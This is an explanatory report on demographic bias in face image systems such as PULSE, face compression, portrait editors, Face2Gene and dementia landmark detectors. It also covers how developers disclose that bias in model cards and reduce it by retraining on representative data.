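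For a system that restores pictures of real people, RDP is the natural starting point, since it amounts to equal error rates across groups. But it can miss serious faults. A program could pass even if it returned the same woman's face for every woman and varied faces for everyone else. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli, 2024) proposes comparing whole collections of pictures instead. Its group perceptual index is the statistical distance between a group's real pictures and the program's restored versions of them. Under this definition, a program is fair if the index is equal for all groups.

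The researchers tested 11 face restoration programs on young and old, Asian and non-Asian faces. Most programs preserved the combined age and ethnicity of old Asian and old non-Asian faces about equally badly, so RDP showed little difference between the two groups. The new index showed that old Asian faces came out worse, and a separate check found that the programs lost the ethnicity of these faces more often. The researchers made all four versions of the test faces from celebrity photographs with an image editor, so the faces were synthetic. The index can be equally bad for every group, so a tester needs to look at its level as well as the gap between groups.

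Ohayon and colleagues also proved that if blurring makes two groups overlap more than they did in the original pictures, no program can restore both groups perfectly. Part of the error then comes from information missing from the input, so neither better data nor a better search can remove it completely.

### Retraining on balanced faces

Laszkiewicz and colleagues ran the experiment that was missing in 2020, training five upsampling methods on skewed faces and again on balanced ones. The balanced set, FairFace, had about 87,000 training pictures spread roughly evenly over seven racial groups. The skewed set, UnfairFace, was a subset of about 20,000 that copied the racial mix of a popular celebrity dataset. More than 80% of its faces were white, and only 0.05%, or about ten pictures, were Southeast Asian.

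Besides PULSE and Posterior Sampling, the comparison included pSp, which learns to map a blurred picture directly to a point in StyleGAN's latent space, and fair-pSp, a version with extra training steps meant to protect minority groups. The fifth method, DDRM, uses a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise in stages. Each method enlarged 1,400 test pictures, 200 per group, from 16 × 16 to 128 × 128 pixels. A classifier then detected whether the apparent race had changed.

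The benchmark has three fairness measures. Each starts with a share rⱼ for every group j:

- For RDP, rⱼ = eⱼ / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ), where eⱼ is the share of group j's pictures whose apparent race changed and k is the number of groups.
- For PR, rⱼ is group j's share of all the outputs.
- For diversity, rⱼ is group j's share of the outputs when the input is meant to carry no information about race.

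The discrepancy score measures how far these shares are from equal:

discrepancy = k × Σ (rⱼ − 1/k)²

A score of 0 means all groups have equal shares. The maximum with seven groups is 6, reached when one group has the entire share. The benchmark also reports the largest single deviation, max |rⱼ − 1/k|.

The paper defines RDP by success rates but calculates the score from error rates. Both give 0 when the groups are equal, but otherwise the scores can differ a lot. With two groups and error rates of 1% and 3%, the score is 0.25. With error rates of 30% and 50%, it is only 0.06. A reader therefore needs the error rates as well as the discrepancy:

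| Method | Race error, skewed training | Race error, balanced training | RDP discrepancy, skewed | RDP discrepancy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| pSp | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| fair-pSp | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Posterior Sampling | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DDRM | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

DDRM had the highest error on skewed data and improved the most with balanced faces, so most of its problem came from its training set. Balanced faces spread PULSE's errors more evenly across groups but barely improved how well it preserved apparent race on average. Posterior Sampling hardly changed, though its pictures tended to be blurry. The extra training steps in fair-pSp cut the error from 0.56 to 0.46 on the same skewed faces.

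The diversity test gives clearer evidence against PULSE's algorithm. Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged all the test pictures from each group, shrank the averages to 4 × 4 pixels and ran each method on them 100 times. They left out pSp and fair-pSp, which always give the same output for the same input. After skewed training, almost all of PULSE's faces were white, for a score of 5.67. After balanced training, none were white and most were Southeast Asian or Latino, for a score of 2.43. If the data were the only cause, balanced training should have given a more even mix than this. It did for DDRM, whose score fell from 5.20 to 0.08, and for Posterior Sampling, whose score fell from 2.85 to 0.24, though both still produced too few Black faces. A 4 × 4 average still has an overall brightness and colour, so the inputs may have carried some information.

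Every method failed every fairness test applied to it, even after balanced training. A failure means that the shares differed from equality by more than chance would explain, but the differences could still be small. With 1,400 pictures, a method passed the PR test only if its discrepancy was below about 0.009. DDRM failed with a discrepancy of 0.04 after balanced training, but would have passed with the same discrepancy on 200 pictures.

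The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of balance. First, the balanced set was more than four times as large as UnfairFace, so the improvements may come partly from its size. Second, the improvements may come from having enough pictures of each minority rather than from equal shares. UnfairFace already contained at least 16,000 white faces, most of those in FairFace, so the switch to the balanced set mainly added other groups. The number of Southeast Asian faces, for example, rose from about ten to more than 10,000. A balanced set of 20,000 faces would have helped to separate these explanations. The difference matters because a developer might be able to add pictures of minorities without discarding any others.

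The race classifier is the other weakness, since it is only about 71% accurate on FairFace. The researchers used only test pictures that it had labelled correctly, but it could still mislabel the outputs. A change from East Asian to Southeast Asian also counted as just as much of an error as a change from Black to white. Broader categories are easier to classify. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), which used four groups, reports that the same classifier was 90% accurate for race.

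### Balanced by race but not by skin tone

Race can be too coarse a category for finding the cause. *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studied nine models that compress pictures of faces into very little data and then rebuild them. Like upsampling programs, these models have to fill in missing detail. Under heavy compression, African faces came out with lighter skin, while other groups' skin changed less. The usual measures of picture quality were almost identical across races, so they would not have revealed the problem.

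The researchers then changed the training faces. One racially balanced dataset reduced the gap at moderate compression, but another, FairFace, did not help and sometimes made the gap worse. The gap remained when they trained only on African faces, and shrank clearly only when they trained a model solely on African faces with the darkest of six skin types. They attribute this to a model fitting the most common skin tones within a group, which makes the darkest faces come out too light. A developer who had only balanced the data by race might have wrongly concluded that the data were not the cause.

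Some of the measured gap came from the classifier. When the researchers blurred the original photographs, the classifier assigned more than 30% of African faces to a lighter skin type, while similar mistakes in other groups stayed at or below 6%. Human annotators confirmed that the lightening was partly real. They also became worse at recognising the original skin type of African faces, though their accuracy fell less than the classifier's. The same problem could affect the UnfairFace results, because Posterior Sampling and DDRM both produce blurry pictures.

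The type of model also mattered. When trained on the same faces, diffusion models lightened African skin the most, and the one generative adversarial network, the same type of model as StyleGAN, lightened it the least. But that network was the worst at preserving eye shape, a fault that mainly affected Asian faces. Changing the type of model could therefore move the harm from one group to another.

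### Similar faults in newer programs

Image editors lighten skin even when they start from a clear portrait, so missing information can't fully explain the lightening. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that editors lightened the skin in 72–75% of portraits of Indian and Black people, compared with 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. The apparent race changed in up to 14% of Indian portraits and 1% of white ones.

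*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found little or no skin-tone bias in how most of the models it tested carried out the edits users asked for, but significant demographic bias in over-editing, meaning changes nobody asked for. Unrequested skin lightening is a form of over-editing, so the two studies are compatible. A test that only checks whether the editor followed the instruction would miss this lightening.

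Developers do not always test the cause they name. *Learning a Delighting Prior for Facial Appearance Capture in the Wild* (2026) describes a program that removes lighting effects from face images and is biased towards lighter skin. The paper attributes this bias to unbalanced training data and recommends collecting a more balanced set. This explanation is plausible, but the compression study shows why the new set should also be balanced by skin tone.

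More realistic training pictures don't necessarily reduce bias either. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), training on low-resolution faces made recognition more accurate, but the spread of false match rates across four racial groups sometimes grew and sometimes shrank.

If the input lacks the necessary information, a program can use other sources. *FaceMe* (2025) restores a damaged picture using other photographs of the same person, which reduces guesswork. This could help with a family album but not with a picture of an unknown suspect. *HonestFace* (2025) reports that its method keeps eye and skin colour where two other recent methods change them. Neither result shows that the errors are equal across groups.

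A correction can do harm if it targets the wrong cause. *Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks* (2026) traces a green tint on skin to training small retouching programs on artificially degraded photographs. Changing the loss to penalise excess green reduced the tint in three types of model. On real pairs of photographs, where there was little tint to begin with, the same change shifted skin towards magenta and raised the overall colour error from 9.68 to 11.07. The paper therefore recommends the correction only for programs trained on artificially degraded photographs.

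## Writing the disclosure

A developer who has measured a gap between groups, and has some idea of its cause, still has to describe it in enough detail for other people to act. Someone choosing a face matcher for an airport, for example, needs to judge whether the developer's test resembled that airport. A usable disclosure gives:

- the populations in the training and test data, with the number of people from each group
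- each group's error rate at a stated threshold, with an interval
- the groups, and combinations of groups, that nobody tested
- the conditions of capture, such as camera, lighting and pose
- the intended uses and the excluded ones
- the suspected cause of any gap, and whether anyone has tested that explanation
- what a deployer must test before use, on how many people, and what result should stop the launch

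The last item matters because the developer usually doesn't know the buyer's cameras or population.

### Model cards and the smile detector

Developers now mostly use model cards to disclose bias in released models. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed these in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as one- or two-page documents with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under "factors", developers list everything likely to affect performance, then everything they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. This makes it harder to leave out a group without saying so.

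Their example card describes a program that detects smiles, trained and tested on photographs of celebrities. The card lists suitable uses, such as finding smiling photographs or describing pictures to blind people, and lists judging emotions as unsuitable. It reports four error rates by age and sex, separately and combined, at a threshold of 0.5. The 95% intervals come from bootstrapping, which means redrawing random samples from the test data many times and recalculating the error rates each time.

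The clearest problem was a high false discovery rate for older men, meaning that many of the smiles the program reported on their faces were not smiles. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that further training on pictures of older men may help. But the false discovery rate also depends on how many of the people pictured are smiling. Suppose that in every group the program detects 90% of real smiles and has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning it reports a smile on 5% of unsmiling faces. If half of a group is smiling, about 5% of the reported smiles are wrong, but if only a quarter is smiling, about 14% are wrong. Readers therefore also need the false positive rate, which the card gives.

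The card lists race and skin type as relevant but states that the test did not cover them. This disclosure is honest, but a buyer still has no error rate for darker-skinned people.

### PULSE's model card

Menon and colleagues added a model card to the PULSE paper that covers the search procedure and StyleGAN separately, so someone who replaces StyleGAN with another generator can tell which facts still apply. They limit the face version to use "purely as an art project" and rule out using it for identification. They also report that the standard test set was almost 90% white and warn that bias may go unnoticed across the field as a result. They acknowledge that the success rate, the share of runs that find a match, is a poor measure.

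These admissions are useful, but the card never plainly states that PULSE tends to turn people of colour into white people. It refers readers to another study for StyleGAN's biases. It also cites PULSE's results by group under a table number that does not exist in the paper, and those results have no intervals.

The card cites a lack of computing power as the reason it has no intersectional results. According to the paper, PULSE takes about five seconds per picture on one graphics processor. At that rate, testing 14 groups defined by race and sex, with 100 pictures each and five runs per picture, would have taken about ten hours. That seems feasible, even if testing finer groupings was not.

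The PULSE card's last three caveats come almost word for word from the smile detector's card. One is that the evaluation "does not capture race or skin type", although the team had just tested PULSE by race. Kurenkov noticed the resemblance in his article for The Gradient and took it as a sign that developers already had good practice to follow. He was right, but a developer who borrows a caveat should check that it is true of the new model.

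The card is too reassuring when it says PULSE demonstrates that face recognition is impossible from blurry or low-resolution images. PULSE shows only that more than one face can match such an image. The image could still make one of five suspects much more likely than the others to be the person pictured.

| What a reader needs | Smile detector's card | PULSE's card |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test populations | Names the dataset, without group sizes | Names the datasets; says the test set is almost 90% white |
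| Results by group, with intervals | Yes, by age and sex | No |
| Groups not tested | Race and skin type | Intersections; wrongly adds race |
| Conditions of capture | Lists camera, lighting and humidity, untested | Lists lighting, pose and others, untested |
| Intended and excluded uses | Yes | Yes |
| Suspected cause | No | Only a reference to a study of StyleGAN |
| Tests before use | Describes an ideal dataset | Recommends a better dataset, with no pass mark |

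### Making a vague warning usable

The disclosure "may perform worse on some groups" is true of almost every face system, so it can't help anyone choose between them. A developer could instead write the following about a face detector. The figures in this example are invented.

> This program finds faces in webcam pictures so that video-call software can centre them. We trained it on 200,000 pictures, of which 4% showed people with the darkest skin tones. In March 2026 we tested it on 2,000 adult students, using one picture of each, taken at home on their own laptop. It missed 60 of the 1,000 students with the darkest skin tones (6.0%, 95% interval 4.7% to 7.6%) and 8 of the 1,000 with the lightest (0.8%, 0.4% to 1.6%). Half the pictures of the darkest-skinned students were taken in dim rooms, and these accounted for 51 of the 60 misses. We suspect underexposure, but have not checked whether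 better lighting fixes the problem for the same students. We did not test children, people with medium skin tones or people with face coverings, and we have no results by sex. This program should not be used to flag exam candidates. Anyone planning another use should first test it on their own cameras with at least 500 people from each group, and should not launch it if it misses more than five in any group.

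An exam company with 10,000 candidates in the darkest-skinned group could estimate that the detector would miss about 600 of them, if their rooms and webcams resembled those in the test. It would then have a reason to choose another detector. The disclosure also lets buyers challenge the pass mark. Five misses in 500 are compatible with a true rate of about 2%, which a buyer may consider too high.

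### How completely developers fill in model cards

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards from October 2022 on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% covered limitations and 15% covered evaluation. Developers who gave results tended to report one figure for a whole test set.

There has been little sign of improvement since. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an extraction tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found documented technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. Most of these models generate text. Among the 1,082 image classifiers, which are closer to face analysis, the figures were 20% and 4%.

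The tool found no statement of intended use for any model, so it probably misses some content. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, and the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion has a section on intended use.

Estimates of how many model cards discuss bias vary widely. A manual inspection in *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that 96% of cards lacked the section on bias, risks and limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60 of 100 cards covered bias and fairness, though often superficially. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models. Almost all had cards, and 183 of those cards contained a keyword related to harmful bias.

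The studies used different samples and counted different things, and a keyword search can't distinguish a passing mention from a table of results. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, with no test method or observed failures. Far fewer cards, then, probably give usable results by group than mention bias. Chae and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation.

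Vinasiththamby's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Analyzing Representation and Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, examined three face datasets and found large demographic imbalances in two. The documentation often did not discuss what such imbalances would mean for users, and even described datasets as diverse when some groups were badly underrepresented.

Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. Recruiting and testing enough people from every group takes far longer, which may be one reason results by group are so rare.

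### Whether readers act on disclosures

The evidence here is thinner. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 people who build software with other people's language models. When choosing a model, 37.5% considered documentation critical and 40.3% considered model size critical. If documentation was missing, they looked on other sites, tested the model themselves or relied on signals from other users. Only about 5% of the people invited took part, and those who called documentation critical may not read it.

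After 42 models received new cards, weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16, while a comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group. Better cards may therefore attract users, but downloads don't measure whether anyone heeded a warning, and a good warning should sometimes reduce downloads.

More detail can also make readers less critical. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Some participants saw only basic information about the model, a candidate's profile and the prediction. Others also saw accuracy figures, charts and similar candidates. This extra information was correct but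 didn't help them judge fairness. Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the rest. Of the 28 who saw the least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

These participants were members of the public looking at single predictions, so developers reading a model card might react differently. Still, it would be sensible to put the worst group's error rate near the top of a card, before the architecture and overall accuracy. None of these studies measured whether a card led anyone to reject or fix a model.

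### How disclosure fails

Even a complete disclosure can come too late, as PULSE's card did. Mitchell and colleagues intended cards to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its risks, so the work has to start before release. It also has to continue afterwards, as their second example shows. The first version of a program that detects abusive comments performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. A card for the later version would mislead anyone still running the first.

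Warnings can also get lost when people pass a model on. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced how people adapted models in a set of 1.86 million. When someone published an adapted model, its card was on average about half as long as the original's. About 30% of adapted models had cards whose wording indicates that they were generated automatically. A short card may link to the original, where readers can still find some of the lost text. Licences also tended to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent conflict with the original terms.

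An exclusion such as PULSE's "art project" is weak if it appears only in a model card. Chae and colleagues explain that use restrictions are generally unenforceable unless they are part of a binding licence, and 61% of the models they studied had permissive licences that leave little room for such restrictions. Developers should put exclusions in the licence and, where possible, in the software. PULSE could have stamped "invented face" on every picture, a label that would have reached people who saw the pictures on Twitter but never opened the paper.

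The people whose faces a system processes often never see the disclosure. Mitchell and colleagues hoped these people would use model cards to seek remedies, but a student flagged during an exam may not even know which face detector the software uses. Akash Satheesan had to work out for himself which one Proctorio used. The instructions the EU will require go to deployers. British police bodies were late to disclose a bias they knew about. An operator should publish the error rates for each group where people encounter the system, and give them a way to challenge a result.

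Finally, an organisation might publish a disclosure instead of fixing the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting tests of language models, warns of "safetywashing", where developers present a high score for complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing. Even rigorous testing would not fix a system in use. If the exam company published the invented figures above but kept using the detector, it would still miss 6% of its darkest-skinned students and could flag them as suspicious. In its disclosure, the company should say what it will correct and by when, and confirm that the flags will stay off until then.

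## Correcting the system with data from the people it will serve

An exam company whose face detector misses 6% of its darkest-skinned students can switch off its flags in a day, but it still needs a detector that works. Developers usually fix the detector by training it further on faces like those it missed. This often helps a great deal, but it can also create a new kind of error on the same people, which a developer who checks only for the old error won't notice.

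### Steps in a correction

1. Describe the population of use, including ages, ancestry, skin tones and health, as well as the cameras, the rooms and what people will be doing.
2. Compare that description with the training data, and list the groups and conditions that the data lack.
3. Set aside a test set of local people before any retraining begins.
4. Collect photographs for the groups and conditions on the list, or give more weight to those already in the data.
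5. Retrain the model.
6. Retest it on the people set aside, for every group and every kind of error, against limits fixed in advance.

The first two steps need finer categories than most datasets use. People in long-term care are over 83 on average (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025, *SynPain*), while BP4D, a well-known facial expression dataset, covers people aged 18 to 29. A developer who recorded both groups as "adults" would miss this difference in age.

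The third step is to split the data by person, not by picture. If some of a person's photographs go into training and others into the test, the model may do well only because it was trained on that face. The developer should also not use the test set until the end. Someone who tries twenty retrained versions and keeps the one with the best test score has partly fitted the model to the test.

Reweighting is cheaper than collecting. The developer multiplies each photograph's term in the training error by a weight w:

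L(f) = Σ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Suppose a dataset has 9,500 people from group A and 500 from group B. Weighting each person in A by about 0.53 and each person in B by 10 makes each group count for half of the total. But this adds no new faces from group B, and the model may memorise the 500 it has. Statisticians measure the loss of precision from weighting with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is 1,900, so an average over the 10,000 weighted people is about as noisy as one over 1,900 unweighted people. Reweighting is therefore most useful when a group is outnumbered but still large.

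Discarding pictures from the larger group can also make a model less accurate. *Strategies to Mitigate Age-Related Bias in Machine Learning*, a review of eight studies, describes how Liang and others estimated age from brain scans. They evened out the ages by cutting 2,026 scans to 782. The average error rose from 6.8 years to 8.0, and the bias against older people stayed the same.

### Why population shares are a poor guide

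In the 2021 census, 4% of people in England and Wales were Black. A proportional dataset of 10,000 people would include about 400 Black people, or only about 50 of each sex in each of four age bands.

Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues argue in *Representation in AI Evaluations* (2023) that the amount of data a community needs is not necessarily proportional to its size. In their example, a filter for hate speech in Portuguese has to handle a word that means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil, and a random sample of online posts would be mostly Brazilian. The amount needed depends on how much a group's cases vary and how far they differ from everyone else's.

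A fixed budget shows what is at stake. Suppose a country is 95% group A and 5% group B, and a developer can afford to photograph 10,000 people for training. Assume that each group's error rate depends only on n, the number of its own members in the training data:

error = 1% + 100%/√n

The 1% is error that no amount of data removes.

| Split of the budget | People from A | People from B | Error, A | Error, B | Overall error in the population |
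|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,500 | 500 | 2.03% | 5.47% | 2.20% |
| Lowest overall error | 8,750 | 1,250 | 2.07% | 3.83% | 2.16% |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.41% | 2.41% | 2.41% |

Compared with the proportional split, the equal split raises group A's error by about 0.4 percentage points and lowers group B's by about 3.1. The middle row shows that even a developer who cared only about the overall error should give group B more than its population share. The curve flattens as n grows, so an extra face from group A improves the model much less than an extra face from group B. With this curve, the overall error is lowest when each group's number of faces is proportional to its population share raised to the power 2/3, which gives group B about 12% of the budget.

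These results depend on the assumptions. In practice a model learns something about group B from group A's faces, so the gap is smaller than in the table. Group B may also be harder to learn, perhaps because its photographs are darker. If its error curve is 1% + 150%/√n, an equal split gives an error of 3.1% for group B and 2.4% for group A, and equal errors would require about 3,100 people from A and 6,900 from B.

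A developer can estimate the real curves by training on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and plotting each group's error. Some curves flatten early. The review *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* cites earlier work in which software for recognising facial movements stopped improving once its training data included about 60 people. If a group's error has stopped falling, more photographs of the same kind are unlikely to help.

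### Down syndrome in African children

Face2Gene, an app from FDNA, compares a photograph of a patient's face with those of people who have known genetic syndromes and lists the ten closest matches. Doctors use the list to decide which genetic tests to order. The app could be most useful where laboratories are scarce, as in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

In *Facial Dysmorphism Is Influenced by Ethnic Background of the Patient* (2017), Lumaka, Cosemans and colleagues tested the app on 19 African patients with Down syndrome, 54 African patients with an intellectual disability but not Down syndrome, and 20 Flemish patients with Down syndrome. They then had the app retrained on 110 other African patients, half of whom had the syndrome. The patients with the syndrome came from Congo, Rwanda and a clinic in Paris.

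| Patients tested | Down syndrome in the top ten, before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 19 African, with Down syndrome | 7 (36.8%) | 18 (94.7%) |
| 54 African, without Down syndrome | 0 (0%) | 46 (85.2%) |
| 20 Flemish, with Down syndrome | 16 (80.0%) | 14 (70.0%) |

The improvement in the first row is real despite the small sample, since the 95% intervals do not overlap (roughly 19% to 59% before retraining and 75% to 99% after). The paper's abstract reports that improvement but leaves out the second row, which shows that the retrained app suggested Down syndrome for most African patients who did not have it.

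Before retraining, Down syndrome appeared on seven of the African patients' lists, and all seven patients had it. Afterwards it appeared on 64 lists, and 18 of those patients (28%) had it. Since 26% of all the African patients tested had the syndrome, a doctor could now learn almost nothing from seeing it on a patient's list.

Lumaka and colleagues suspect that the app's comparison data included too few African patients with other syndromes and too few unaffected Africans. The app may therefore have learned to associate Down syndrome with African faces in general. They expect that adding more African cases with other diagnoses will fix this, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

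A doctor who counted only the cases where the retrained app ranked Down syndrome first would get far fewer false alarms, though possibly still too many. The paper reports the average of 1/rank for each group, 0.88 for the African patients with the syndrome and 0.42 for those without. Together with the published ranks, these averages imply that the app put Down syndrome first for at least 16 of the 19 patients who had it, and for at most 20 of the 54 who didn't.

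The study included no newborns, although early diagnosis matters most for counselling the family and caring for the child. Two of its authors sat on FDNA's scientific advisory board.

Later evidence from Colombia is more encouraging. In *Population-specific facial traits and diagnosis accuracy of genetic and rare diseases*, Face2Gene ranked Down syndrome first for every Colombian patient who had it. Their average similarity score did not differ significantly from that of European patients. However, the Colombian scores ranged from very high to very low, while the European scores went no lower than medium, so a cut-off on the score could miss more Colombian patients. The Colombian result also covers only people with the syndrome, so it doesn't measure how often the system raises false alarms, and the Congolese test shows why a clinic needs to know that too.

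### Pain in older adults with dementia

People with severe dementia often can't say that they are in pain, so researchers are building software to detect it from their faces. Much of this software starts with facial landmark detection, which marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Errors in placing these points can carry over into the pain score.

In 2019 Babak Taati and colleagues at the Toronto Rehabilitation Institute and elsewhere tested facial landmark detectors on 86 older adults, 42 of whom had dementia. Cameras had recorded their faces while a physiotherapist moved their limbs to find painful areas. According to the pain review, the detectors did significantly worse on people with dementia, and retraining on representative faces improved them significantly. According to the review of age bias, adding more faces with dementia raised the share of pictures in which an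 older method, the active appearance model, placed the landmarks acceptably from 87% to 91%. A neural network, the face alignment network, stayed at about 90%.

The same group then ran a larger comparison. Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, tested seven methods as supplied and retrained four of them on pictures of these older adults. They always tested on a person whose pictures they had left out of training. A detection failed if the average error was more than 5% of the face's diagonal. These are the failure rates for the whole face, seen from the front:

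| Method | Healthy, before | Dementia, before | Healthy, after | Dementia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active appearance model | 12.2% | 28.3% | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| Face alignment network | 18.5% | 38.1% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| CLNF | 28.1% | 36.6% | 12.2% | 24.1% |
| CFSS | 19.9% | 34.2% | 43.5% | 63.1% |

Asgarian and colleagues conclude that retraining cannot reduce the gap in failure rates between people with dementia and healthy people, but their figures are mixed. The gap fell from 19.6 percentage points to 5.8 for the face alignment network and from 16.1 to 10.4 for the active appearance model, while it widened for the other two models. The relative figures support the conclusion better. With the face alignment network, people with dementia went from about 2.1 times the failure rate of healthy people to 2.5 times, because the healthy group's failure rate fell by a larger proportion.

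For a care home, the fall from 38.1% to 9.8% is the most important result. A resident is better off with the retrained network even though the ratio got worse. A home whose contract limited only the ratio would have had to reject the retrained network.

CFSS, which searches through possible face shapes, got worse for everyone. Asgarian and colleagues suggest this was because the 688 new pictures were far fewer than those in its original training set. By contrast, they fine-tuned the face alignment network, which means they continued training the existing model on the new pictures. They kept most of its layers fixed, so it did not lose what it had already learned. Fine-tuning is usually the safer choice when the local dataset is small.

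Adding training data from other sources sometimes helped. When the researchers trained CLNF on pictures of the older adults and of people with shoulder pain, the difference between the healthy and dementia groups was no longer significant, though this does not prove it was zero. Their significance tests also compared individual pictures, eight from each person, so the differences they did find are probably less certain than they appear.

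Taati found in 2019 that software for detecting individual facial movements did no worse on people with dementia than on healthy people. The pain review suggests that this may be because it did poorly on both, so the result is not evidence of fairness.

### Where balanced data help and where they don't

In 2019, NIST found that some Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter outside the laboratory. Many algorithms, by contrast, falsely matched Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces in one-to-one comparisons. But NIST tested finished algorithms without seeing the training data, and the Chinese developers may have differed from the rest in other ways. A buyer in Lagos also cannot predict how well an algorithm will work there from its low error rate on East Asian faces.

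A controlled experiment supports the same explanation. *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes retraining the recognition network VGG-Face on three sets of about 105,000 pictures each. One set had 304 white people, another 304 Asian people, and the third 152 of each. The network trained on Asian faces became better at identifying Asian people than white people, and the one trained on equal numbers of both showed no bias. Because the sets were almost the same size, the amount of data can't explain the difference.

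However, training on equal numbers of faces from each group does not always give equal errors. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, found that training only on African faces produced less bias across races than training on a balanced set, as did training on sets skewed towards African faces. Balanced data also left results unequal in the earlier experiments on sex and on face upsampling.

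These results are consistent with each other if some groups' faces are harder for a model to learn than others'. Equal numbers of pictures are enough when two groups are about equally hard, but a harder group needs more than half of the data. If part of that group's error comes from poor light or hair over the face, extra pictures may not close the gap. A developer should therefore start with an equal split, then measure each group's error and adjust. Gwilliam and colleagues also found that adding pictures of people already in the dataset, instead of new people, can raise accuracy across races. This could reduce the number of volunteers a developer needs for training, though not for testing.

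New data mainly help the groups they cover. The review of age bias describes work by Zou and others on FG-Net, a dataset for age estimation in which 87% of the people are 30 or younger. They added pictures from Wikipedia, mostly of people in their forties and fifties, and the error for those ages fell to about the level for younger adults. They added very few pictures of people over 60, and the average error was still 17 years for people in their sixties and 30 years for people in their seventies, compared with 10 years or less for every younger group.

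### Generated faces

A developer can also train the system on generated faces, with the mix of age, sex and ancestry needed for the people it will serve. This avoids asking for photographs from volunteers who are frail or hard to find. It works less well if the generated faces are less varied than real ones.

Earlier researchers copied real expressions of pain onto generated faces and used the results to train a pain detector. Taati and colleagues report that the detector did not improve. They suggest this may be because the expressions still came from the same few real people, or because the facial movements did not transfer accurately.

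They used a commercial image generator to produce both the faces and the expressions in their own dataset. The 10,710 pictures come in pairs, one neutral and one with an expression, and are spread roughly evenly over five ethnic groups, two sexes and two age groups, 20 to 35 and over 75. Adding generated faces of the right age to the training data raised a detector's average precision on real patients by 7% in relative terms. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the detector ranks pictures showing pain above the others, so a 7% rise would take a score of 0.50 to about 0.54. Even with this modest gain, a care home would still need the error rate for each group of its own residents.

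It is also hard to check that generated expressions of pain are realistic. Taati and colleagues used a commercial program, FaceReader, to score the expressions on a clinical scale from 0 to 16. As expected, faces in pain scored higher on average (6.7) than neutral faces (2.9). But a neutral face should score close to zero, so either the program or the faces are somewhat inaccurate.

Generated faces are more useful for finding possible gaps. FaceReader failed to produce a reading for 11.4% of the generated pictures of Black people, 6.0% for South Asian people and 1.0% for white people. A developer can run such a test in an afternoon on groups that real pain datasets barely include. But generators have their own biases, as StyleGAN did, and faults in the pictures may have caused some of the failures. Developers need to confirm any gap found this way on real people, and should never use generated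 faces in place of the local test set.

### Remedies that don't change the training data

Better photographs can help when the cause is lighting, distance or pose. In the invented disclosure for a webcam detector, 51 of the 60 missed students with the darkest skin were in dim rooms. A prompt to switch on a lamp might help the detector find many of them. But the other nine were among 500 students in better light, a miss rate of 1.8%, which is above the developer's own limit of 1%, so better lighting alone would not have been enough. The prompt also puts the work on the students whom the software serves worst, and it can't improve pictures that have already been taken, such as those from an old security camera.

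An operator can also change the match threshold, as British police did with a search system that had a known bias. This takes minutes and needs no new data, but it trades false matches for missed ones. The trade is better when the scores for right and wrong answers are further apart. If the scores overlap heavily for one group, no threshold will work well for that group, and the model has to improve.

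A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This makes its remaining answers more reliable, but it can leave some groups waiting for a person more often than others. If a care home saw the same failure rates as in the FaceReader test, nurses would have to assess Black residents by eye about eleven times as often as white ones. Many care homes are short of staff, so some of those checks might not happen. An operator should report how often the system declines for each group and how long people then wait.

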